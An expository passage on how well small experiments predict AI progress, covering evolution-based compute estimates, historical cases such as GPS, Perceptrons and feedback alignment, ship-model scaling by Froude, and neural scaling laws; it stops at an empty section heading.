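Simulating the evolution of life is a proposed unbounded solution with unusual evidence behind it. A detailed enough simulation should eventually produce intelligent creatures, because evolution produced them on Earth. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the case to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution can produce human intelligence, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

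Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) separates two versions of this argument. In the first, the success of evolution, a blind process, suggests that the problem is not extremely difficult, so engineers should be able to solve it in their own way. This requires some confidence in engineers, based on evidence other than evolution. In the second, engineers copy evolution itself, using computers fast enough to match natural selection. They run genetic algorithms, which make many varied copies of a program, test them, keep the best and repeat.

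The computing power needed for the second version can be roughly estimated. Shulman and Bostrom start with 10¹⁹ insects, give each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any one time. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated life, and a realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million. They consider a wider range, from about 1 operation to about 10¹⁰. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year also requires running 10⁹ times faster than real time. They put the total at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although the figures they list multiply to about 10³⁴ at the low end.

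The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10¹⁶. They assumed a tenfold increase every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take about 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and nearly 190 to reach 10⁴⁴.

Engineers could avoid much of this work, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of evolution involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this work might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing. The remaining requirement could therefore be anywhere from 10⁹ operations per second (10³⁴ reduced by 25 orders of magnitude), roughly what a home computer could do around the year 2000, to 10³⁹ (10⁴⁴ reduced by 5), far beyond any machine in prospect. The estimate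 also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which would be enormous if intelligence could evolve only in a physically realistic world. An estimate this uncertain can't show that the method works with any particular amount of computing power.

### What a successful history can show

Both versions also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere, because planets where it never evolved have no observers. Because of this *observation selection effect*, the fact that people evolved may be no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves.

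The effect does not weaken the part of the argument that says a physical system of modest size can be intelligent, because human brains exist and run on very little power, however unlikely their origin was. How much searching it takes to find such a system remains uncertain.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Everyone would be in such a room after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If you add the *self-indication assumption*, your existence also favours hypotheses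 with more people in them. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. This exactly cancels the evidence from the room number, so the probability of heads is one half.

The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the hypothesis that it rarely evolves by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because so many more planets would have observers like us if it evolves easily. This would overwhelm any biological evidence to the contrary. The same assumption makes people certain that there are infinitely many observers like themselves, provided they gave the idea any chance beforehand. Readers who find that hard to accept have reason to distrust what the assumption implies about evolution too. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers are equally likely to find that they have evolved on either hypothesis, so that fact doesn't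 help to decide between them.

Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find it anywhere else, so its evolution on other branches is informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since developed memory, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. This is evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain is not extraordinarily difficult. It is weaker evidence about the remaining distance to human intelligence, because animal brains may work in ways that evolution could not have extended that far, much as a chess program can't be extended to other tasks. The branches may also have depended on the same lucky event. For example, if large brains became an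 advantage only after the dinosaurs died out, then crows, elephants and people all owe their intelligence to that extinction.

Timing provides further evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have an hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and considers only those who succeed. If several of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour, the people who succeed spend roughly the same time on each of those locks, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. They also have about that much time left at the end, so the more hard locks there are, the less time tends to remain.

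Earth may have about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so intelligence appeared after about four fifths of the available time. The chance of completing n hard, or very improbable, steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that completed all the steps in time, the fraction that finished as early as Earth is therefore about 0.8ⁿ. This is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven (a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson), and about two in ten billion for a hundred. So the evolution of intelligence probably did not depend on a long series of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

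This calculation limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was, and a single step could be enough to make intelligence extremely rare. The consequences for AI depend on which step it was. If it was the origin of life, engineers can ignore it, since they don't have to build a cell. If it was some feature of the first nervous systems, which octopuses, crows and people inherited from a common ancestor, engineers might have to find that feature themselves, and they couldn't have learned how hard that would be from the other branches or the timing.

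## How much does success on a small problem show?

Researchers usually try a new method first on a problem small enough for the computers they have. Success proves that the method can solve that problem, and they hope it will also solve larger ones. In the early decades of AI, methods that worked on small problems often failed on larger ones. But some experts who predicted that a method would fail in this way were wrong.

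### Successes that did not grow

Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount that by 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Rand Corporation had concluded that strings of bits in a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world, and that a program could hold rules for drawing conclusions from them. A few years later they and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver (GPS) on this idea. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. For a traveller going from Oxford to Rome, the difference is distance. A flight would reduce it, but flights leave from airports, so the program next works out how to reach one.

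The General Problem Solver (GPS) proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The left bank can hold from zero to three people of each kind, and the boat can be on either side, so there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 arrangements. Almost any orderly search would find the answer, so solving this puzzle is weak evidence that GPS had a good way of choosing actions.

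The number of arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Five numbered blocks can stand in stacks on a table in 501 ways, if the position of each stack doesn't matter. Ten blocks can stand in about 59 million ways, and twenty in about 3 × 10²⁰. If a program has just enough time to search all the arrangements of ten blocks, then on a computer a thousand times as fast it could handle only twelve blocks.

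This growth is known as the *combinatorial explosion*. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) singled it out as a general cause of disappointment in AI. The Science Research Council, which funded British research, had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of the field. He found that general problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly on actual problems. He also found that the successful programs relied on extensive human knowledge about a narrow subject, such as how to infer the structure of a chemical from measurements of its fragments. According to an overview published with the report, his criticism made British academics and funders lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

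Lighthill also had to address a recent success by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose program let a user move blocks around an imaginary table by giving commands in ordinary English. The program carried out the possible commands, queried the ambiguous ones and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill admired the work, but noted that the program resolved ambiguous sentences by proving theorems about the table, which was practical only because there was so little to know about a few blocks. Even then, a large computer could only just sustain a slow conversation. He concluded that the combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending its methods to a much wider subject.

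He was right about those methods. Chatbots can now discuss almost anything, but they are neural networks trained on text, not enlarged versions of Winograd's program.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected to Lighthill's account of the history. He pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics, and that faith in GPS, and later in a programming system called PLANNER, had led to mistaken public predictions about what computers would achieve and when. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

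Lighthill judged existing methods more accurately than he judged the problems themselves. He wrote that recognizing handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". By the 1990s, within the 25 years his forecast covered, neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques. McCarthy made a similar mistake about chess. He thought that master-level play would require programs to recognize patterns of position and play, as well as better methods of searching through moves. Deep Blue went well beyond master level mainly by searching faster and more selectively. Both men knew the weaknesses of existing programs, but this knowledge was a poor guide to what other methods, or much improved versions of the same ones, would do.

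The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, thought that the optimists had committed the *first-step fallacy*, the basic error of assuming that an early success is a step towards a goal that further work will reach. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the fallacy in the 1960s. He compared early success to climbing a hill, which gives no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on.

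The comparison fits GPS well, because being able to search 32 arrangements doesn't show that a program can search 10²⁰. It fits less well when the later steps resemble the earlier ones. A company that has laid a kilometre of railway across a plain has good evidence that it can lay the next kilometre, but not that it can bridge a river further on. How much an early success shows therefore depends on what the remaining steps require.

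Dreyfus went further and claimed there was no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. This doesn't follow from the fallacy, because an uninformative success leaves the question open. His article appeared in 2012, the year a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded many researchers to take large networks seriously.

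### A doubt that proved wrong

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT had doubted for decades that such networks would work well at larger sizes. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* analysed networks with two layers. Each unit in the first layer takes input from some of the points in a picture, and a single final unit adds up the weighted results and compares the total with a threshold. Liu's guide to the book's mathematics reproduces a proof that shows how misleading success on a small problem can be.

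The task is to decide whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. Suppose that each unit in the first layer checks whether all the points in its group are black, and that groups of the same size get the same weight. The weights of the all-black groups are added up, and the total must be at least 1 if the number is odd and at most 0 if it is even. For a picture of four points, suitable weights are 1 for each single point, −2 for each pair, 4 for each group of three and −8 for the group of all four. With three black points, the all-black groups are three single points, three pairs and one group of three, so the total is 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. With four black points, it is 4 − 12 + 16 − 8 = 0.

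Minsky and Papert proved that the weight for a group of k points must be at least 2^(k−1), ignoring its sign. For a picture of 20 by 20 points, the largest weight is therefore at least 2³⁹⁹, or about 10¹²⁰. An experimenter who tried the design only on four points, which it handles easily, would have had no warning that it is hopeless for 400.

In the 1980s researchers began to use backpropagation to train networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert responded in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, warning that these networks' successes on small problems would not carry over to large ones. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) raises the same concern.

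They had good reason to say that the small successes proved little. But they needed further evidence to predict failure, and their theorem about weights doesn't provide it, because it depends on what the units in the first layer can do. Suppose instead that the first unit responds if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are black, and so on up to 400. If their weights alternate between 1 and −1, three black points give a total of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 0. The network now needs 400 units, each of which sees the whole picture, but no weight in the final sum is larger than 1. This shows that suitable weights exist, though not that training would find them.

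Later experience went against the prediction. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and learned from more than a million photographs. Its error rate in the contest was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Its successors are thousands of times larger. Church conjectured in *Emerging trends* (2022) that deep networks "thrive on scale", but added that industrial practice was well ahead of theory. Nobody had deduced in 1988 that this would happen, and theorists still can't fully explain it. Bottou argued in *Foreword* (2017), written for a reissue of *Perceptrons*, that Minsky and Papert had understood something that deep learning research probably still lacks.

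### Ideas that do not suit the machines of their day

A method can also do badly in tests because the available computers run it poorly. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The other ideas may look like failures, so researchers abandon them and progress slows.

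An ordinary neural network has to use all its weights to produce each output, whereas a conventional program can apply a few instructions to a large amount of data, reusing the same small circuit. Neural networks therefore need fast access to a lot of memory and benefit from doing many multiplications at once. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, turned out to be good at this. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) identifies AlexNet, which ran on such chips, as the tipping point.

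It is less clear that hardware held back the neural networks of the 1960s. In an online discussion, *The Perceptron Controversy*, a computer engineer argued that early computers were built with little circuitry because it was expensive, and that neural networks would have needed more than anyone could afford. Another commenter replied that several successes of the 1990s were small enough to have run on earlier machines. TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train. The commenter imagined a special machine with 10⁴ weights stored in magnetic memory, each updated 10⁴ times a second, which would have finished the training in about two days.

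Nobody built that machine, so a general-purpose computer is a safer comparison. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of about 1970, cost roughly five million dollars and performed around ten million operations a second in practice. Training TD-Gammon on it would have taken more than three weeks. This was possible, but few people would have paid for it on a guess that it would work. Hardware was also not the only obstacle, because researchers did not yet know how to train networks with several layers.

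The available hardware can distort present-day tests too. For example, a network with an irregular pattern of connections might need a tenth of the usual number of operations, but a graphics chip might perform them at a twentieth of its usual speed. The network would then take twice as long as an ordinary one, and an experimenter who measured only time would reject it. Counting operations as well would show that it could be ten times as fast as the ordinary network on a chip that handled both equally well.

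Someone would still have to build the chip. Hooker warned that specialized hardware makes it increasingly expensive to pursue unusual ideas, because popular methods keep getting faster. *Beyond Moore's Law* gives the example of text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise and refines a whole passage step by step. Text diffusion might eventually be better than the transformer, today's dominant design, but it lacks efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, partly to give manufacturers a reason to make it.

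### The same methods on small and large problems

These historical cases are hard to interpret because many things changed between the small success and the later outcome. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) made a more controlled comparison in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. They tested several proposed substitutes for backpropagation on image sets of increasing difficulty.

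Backpropagation sends a network's error backward, layer by layer, using the same connection strengths that the network used to send signals forward. Many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this, because the nerve fibres that carry signals forward have no obvious way to copy their strengths to the fibres that carry signals back. *Feedback alignment* avoids the problem by sending the error back through connections with fixed random strengths. *Target propagation* sends back a target for each layer, which is the activity the layer should have produced, and the layer adjusts to come closer to it.

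The easiest set, MNIST, contains small grey pictures of ten handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. On MNIST, many of the substitutes for backpropagation did well. Feedback alignment misread fewer than 2% of the test digits, close to backpropagation's result. On ImageNet, feedback alignment mislabelled about 93% of the photographs, while backpropagation in a network of the same design mislabelled about 71%. A simplified form of target propagation that used no backpropagation mislabelled about 99%, compared with the 99.9% expected from random guessing.

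Even the figure for backpropagation is high, partly because Bartunov and colleagues didn't use identical connection strengths in every part of the picture. Sharing strengths this way is standard in image networks but seems implausible in a brain. All the methods faced the same restriction, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. The gap was especially large in networks whose units each received input from only a small patch of the picture. A researcher who had tested only simpler networks on MNIST would have missed the gap.

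These were failures of particular algorithms. Four months later, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) reported much better results on ImageNet for a method called sign symmetry. To send errors backward through the network, this method uses connection strengths that match the forward ones in sign (positive or negative) but not in size. Networks trained this way came fairly close to the performance of those trained with backpropagation. However, sign symmetry departs less from backpropagation than feedback alignment does, and a brain would still need some way to keep the signs matched. The result therefore supports the general aim of replacing backpropagation, but the method gives up some of the biological realism that motivated the search.

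### How often do bad methods pass?

The substitutes passed the test on MNIST but failed on ImageNet, so passing on MNIST is weak evidence that a method will pass on ImageNet. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how weak it can be.

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 methods, 100 of which would work at their target scale. A small test passes 95% of these good methods and 50% of the 900 bad ones, which is 95 good methods and 450 bad ones. The probability that a passing method is good is therefore 95/545, or about 17%, up from 10% before the test. If the test passed only 5% of the bad methods, or 45, the probability would be 95/140, or about 68%.

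| Share of bad methods that pass | Good methods that pass | Bad methods that pass | Probability that a passing method is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| 20% | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 9 | 91% |

Changing the test so that more good methods pass hardly helps. If all 100 good methods passed, along with half of the 900 bad ones, the probability that a passing method is good would be 100/550, or about 18%. To learn more from a pass, the experimenter needs a test that more of the bad methods fail.

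Repeated attempts can make such a test less informative. Suppose a bad method has a 5% chance of passing, but its inventor tries 20 versions and publishes one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Nearly every good method would also pass, so the probability that a published method is good falls from 68% to about 15%. Readers therefore need to know how many versions the inventor tried.

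Passing several tests is convincing only if the tests catch different faults. With the 50% test, passing a second test of the same quality would raise the probability from 17% to about 29% if the two results were independent. But a bad method that has learned one set of handwritten digits will almost certainly learn another, so testing it on a second set adds very little evidence.

In the first example, 5 good methods and 450 bad ones fail, so a failed method has only about a 1% chance of being good. This figure depends on good methods nearly always passing. But some good methods don't suit the available hardware, and others overtake their rivals only when they are large. If only 60% of good methods pass, 40 of them fail along with the 450 bad ones, so a failed method still has an 8% chance of being good and the experimenter has learned almost nothing from the failure.

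Nobody knows the percentages for AI methods in general, and the 10% at the start is an assumption. But experimenters can estimate how often bad methods pass a particular test by running it on methods that have already failed at a larger scale. Bartunov and colleagues in effect did this for MNIST, and many of those methods passed.

McCarthy complained of a related habit, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone makes a computer do something new and writes a paper announcing it, without coherently explaining how the program works. Readers learn only that the program worked. An explanation of the mechanism would help them judge whether the success depended on something missing from larger problems, as Lighthill did with Winograd's program.

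### When a small model can stand for a large system

Engineers have made reliable predictions from small models for well over a century. In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude towed model ships through a tank to predict the water's drag on full-sized ones. He could not simply multiply the result by the difference in size, because drag comes from both friction and making waves, and these two parts grow at different rates.

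In a simple account, the total drag force R on a ship depends on its length L and speed V, the density ρ and viscosity (resistance to flow) μ of the water, and the strength of gravity g. These six quantities combine into three numbers that have no units, so they are the same whether we measure in metres or feet. The first is the drag coefficient, R/(ρV²L²). The second is the Froude number, V/√(gL), which governs the waves, and the third is the Reynolds number, ρVL/μ, which governs friction. If a ship and a model have the same shape, Froude number and Reynolds number, they must have the same drag coefficient, whatever their sizes.

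A ship 100 metres long is meant to travel at 10 metres a second, and a model of it is 4 metres long. The ship's Froude number is 10/√(9.8 × 100), or about 0.32. The model has the same Froude number at 2 metres a second, and at that speed its waves are a miniature of the ship's. When the Froude numbers match, the drag from making waves grows with the cube of the length. The ship is 25 times as long as the model, so its wave drag is 25³ = 15,625 times the model's.

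But the ship's Reynolds number is about 10⁹, while the model's is about 8 × 10⁶. To match the ship's, the model would have to travel at 250 metres a second, which would completely change the waves. No small model in ordinary water can match both the Froude and Reynolds numbers, so Froude handled the friction separately, using measurements from flat planks.

Suppose that the drag on the model is 30 newtons, and that friction calculated in this way accounts for 20 of them. The other 10 newtons, multiplied by 15,625, correspond to about 156,000 newtons on the ship. If 2,000 square metres of the ship's hull are under water, its friction is about 153,000 newtons by a standard formula, so the total drag is about 309,000 newtons. Multiplying the whole 30 newtons by 15,625 would have given 469,000, which is about 50% too high.

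The method works only if the list includes every quantity that matters, and this one leaves out surface tension, the force that holds a drop of water together. It has little effect on a model 4 metres long, but it would noticeably change the waves around one 10 centimetres long. An engineer who didn't know about surface tension would match the Froude number with the smaller model and still get the wrong answer.

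AI researchers have no comparable list. They know how to adjust some hyperparameters so that values chosen for a small model also suit a larger one, but they can't use this to predict how well a new method will perform. Moving from MNIST to ImageNet changes the size and variety of the images, the number of categories and usually the network. Nobody had a formula that reduced these changes to a few numbers and showed which changes would make feedback alignment fail.

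### The extrapolator's circle

The naval engineer can trust the list because people have measured many full-sized ships. But someone who already had full-scale results for a new AI method would not need a small test. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which discusses it mostly with examples from biology and social science. To justify applying a result from a model to its target, one apparently has to know that the two work alike in the relevant respects. Finding that out seems to require detailed knowledge of the target, "in which case extrapolation would be unnecessary".

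If people assume that results carry over unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise, the inference becomes easier to justify the less they know about the target, because they have fewer reasons to doubt the result. Trott points out this odd consequence in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book.

Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the model. They then compare the model and the target only at steps where an important difference is likely, or at a late step that would show the effects of earlier differences. This requires some knowledge of the target, but researchers don't need to know already whether the cause has the same effect there.

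His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Scientists could not ethically expose people to them in a trial, so they needed to know which animal people resemble. The first stage of breaking down the poison was similar in all three species. In the second stage, mice were very effective at making it harmless, while rats and people were not. In rats, the product also attached to DNA and led to a particular mutation, which scientists also saw in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better model. People also had more of the poison attached to their DNA than rats did, which suggested that the effect in people would be at least as large as in rats. Trott notes a weakness in this last comparison, which used human cells in a dish but rat cells in live animals.

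The target need not work exactly like the model. *Models and mechanisms*, an article that proposes the same approach for animal research, says that an account of extrapolation must explain how extrapolation can succeed even when the model and target differ in ways that affect the result. Froude's treatment of friction meets this requirement because he knew where the model and the ship differed and could calculate the effect of the difference.

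Process tracing works for some AI methods. Lighthill used something like it on Winograd's program. He identified a step, proving theorems about everything on the table, and saw that it would become impractical for a larger subject. He could see this without a larger program because he could estimate how much there would be to search.

A short test on a full-sized network could have given an early warning about feedback alignment. A researcher can train the network briefly and compare the change that feedback alignment makes to the parameters with the change that backpropagation would make. If the two changes point in the same direction, small steps of equal length lower the loss equally. If they differ by 45 degrees, the feedback alignment step lowers the loss about 71% as much, and if they differ by 85 degrees, only about 9% as much. Making this comparison during the first 1% of a training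 run would take at most a few per cent of the full run's computation. A bad result would be a warning but wouldn't prove that the method fails, because feedback alignment depends on the forward connections gradually aligning with the random backward ones, so the angle may improve later.

This approach gives researchers less evidence when no part of the target exists. Many people had already been exposed to aflatoxins, and scientists could examine human cells. But AI researchers can't examine how a method behaves in a model with abilities that no current model has. They can trace the steps in existing models of several sizes and check whether any step changes with size, but they have to assume that no new step appears in the future model.

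Widespread use of a method can also change the conditions in which it was tested. Steel describes an irrigation project that let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first nearly everyone benefited. But landowners now had to harvest in time to plant again, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, who lost wages. Similarly, a spam filter may work well in a trial with a thousand users, when spammers have no reason to notice it. If a large email provider adopts it, spammers will start to write messages that get past it.

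## How far can results from small training runs be extrapolated?

Researchers can predict the loss of a large training run by extending a curve from smaller ones, because loss falls very regularly as models and their training data grow. The curve predicts only the loss, not which abilities come with it, and AI researchers have nothing like the naval engineer's list of quantities for a whole method.

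### Fitting a curve to small runs

Researchers start by choosing several model sizes and training models of each size on different amounts of text. They tune the hyperparameters for every combination and keep the best result, because the curve is supposed to describe the lowest loss that each combination allows. Then they fit a scaling law to these losses. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularized the most widely used one in 2022:

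L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A fitting program finds the values of the other five numbers that best match the measured losses. E is the *irreducible error*, the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text. It is above zero because most sentences can continue in more than one reasonable way. A/N^α is the additional loss due to the model's limited size, and α determines how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the additional loss due to the limited amount of text, and β determines how quickly it shrinks as the amount of text grows.

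*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to training runs at Meta and got E = 1.75, A = 500, α = 0.34, B = 710 and β = 0.31. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.75 + 0.44 + 0.45 = 2.64. For a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text, it gives 1.75 + 0.20 + 0.22 = 2.17. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND, and the larger run needs 100 times as much compute as the smaller one.

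The formula also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. At the best division, increasing either by 1% lowers the loss by the same amount, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. N should therefore grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text. If α is twice β, the best division is 4.6 times the parameters and 21.5 times the text.

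### Keeping hyperparameters right as models grow

A loss forecast assumes that the large run will use good hyperparameters, but searching for them at full size takes too much computing power. When networks are set up in the usual way, the best learning rate for a small model is too high for a large one.

The reason is that the same change to each weight has a larger effect in a wider network, which has more units in each layer. Each unit adds up the outputs of the units in the previous layer, multiplied by weights. Suppose there are 1,000 of these inputs, each about 1 in size. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and weights of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, give a total of about 1. The changes made by training all push the total in the same direction, so they add up instead of canceling. If each weight changes by 0.001, the total can change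 by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step would change the total by 10, which could make training fail.

*Maximal update parametrization*, which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues presented in 2021, compensates for this. With Adam, a common training algorithm, it divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the factor by which the width has grown. It also rescales the initial weights and the output layer. Every layer then learns as fast as it can without its totals growing with the width. If a learning rate of 0.01 works best in a narrow model, an experimenter can enter 0.01 for a wide one too, and the method rescales it for each layer as needed. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The resulting model outperformed the published version, and the tuning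 used 7% as much computing power as the full training run.

This argument is about width, and researchers have since worked out further rules for the number of layers, the length of training and other things that change with scale. Another approach is to fit a curve to the best settings themselves. In the formula that Videau and colleagues used, ten times as much compute per token multiplies the learning rate by 0.37, and ten times as much text multiplies it by 1.9. Both approaches make the large run more likely to reach the loss its developers forecast, but the developers can't use either one to make that forecast.

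### The first large forecasts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss followed simple power laws over many orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the loss as proportional to N^−0.076, D^−0.095 or C^−0.050, depending on whether the number of parameters (N), the amount of training data (D) or the computing power used for training (C) varies. Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters.

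A small error in a loss forecast can mean a large error in the compute needed. If loss scales as compute to the power −0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. If the forecast is 5% too low, reaching the predicted loss would take almost three times the planned compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated that, as compute (C) grows, the number of parameters (N) should grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens (D) as C^0.27. A developer with 1,000 times the compute would then train a model 155 times as large on only 6.5 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, or about 32 times each in this example. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion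 parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with a similar amount of compute.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that early language models were trained on too little text because of the 2020 advice. Later studies traced the problem with that advice to choices that mainly affect small models, including how to count parameters. A language model needs an output layer that gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and in a small model this layer can have more parameters than the rest of the model combined. It accounts for 3.2 million of the 3.5 million parameters that Lourie and colleagues count in their smallest model, and 52 million of the 270 million in their largest. Leaving it out would make the smallest model appear about 15 times smaller but the largest only 1.2 times smaller, which changes the slope of the curve.

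Another cause was the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate gradually rises. A warm-up that is too long takes up much of a short run but little of a long one, so it makes small models look worse than they are. According to the studies, hyperparameters that suited some model sizes better than others were also a cause.

According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss by fitting a curve with a term for irreducible error to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The final loss, measured on program code that was not in the training data, was close to the curve.

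The forecast came before the result, so it is good evidence that a developer can sometimes predict loss across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. It doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed, and companies have little reason to publicize the ones that miss. OpenAI also did not publish the model sizes or the fitted constants.

### How much tuning small models need

Outside the large companies, researchers have had trouble getting reliable forecasts from small models. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found that many scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. They argue that the main problem is poor tuning.

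They trained language models of seven sizes, each about twice the size of the last, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. For each run they chose seven hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate and the amount of text the model processes before each parameter update. They did more than 800 runs at each of the four smallest sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters, and fitted the formula to the best results. They used the next two sizes to make decisions about their procedure and reserved the largest, with 64 runs, for the final test.

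They then repeated the fit with smaller searches. With 4 settings per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, a law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. With their full search, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character (another unit of loss).

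Other improvements made the forecasts more precise but were not needed to see the law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the squared error at the test size by 98%, and tuning separately for each amount of text cut it by 50%. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. The choice between them could still have mattered in the conflict between Kaplan and Hoffmann, which was about how to divide a budget, because a formula that forecasts the loss well can still be wrong about the best division.

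Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Poor tuning will usually make the small models look worse than they should, so the fitted curve falls too steeply and the forecast for a large model is too optimistic.

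Lourie and colleagues link this to the *effective number of hyperparameters*, roughly how many independent changes to the settings affect the loss near its lowest point. They estimate that this number drops to one as models grow. In an idealized case without random noise, the gap between the best of M random settings and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number. Trying 100 settings when γ is 2 gets as close to the optimum as trying about 14 when γ is 1, or 858 when γ is 3.

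Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each training run takes little compute. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Training one model with a billion parameters then takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million parameters, or 65,536 models with 4 million.

### Why errors grow with distance

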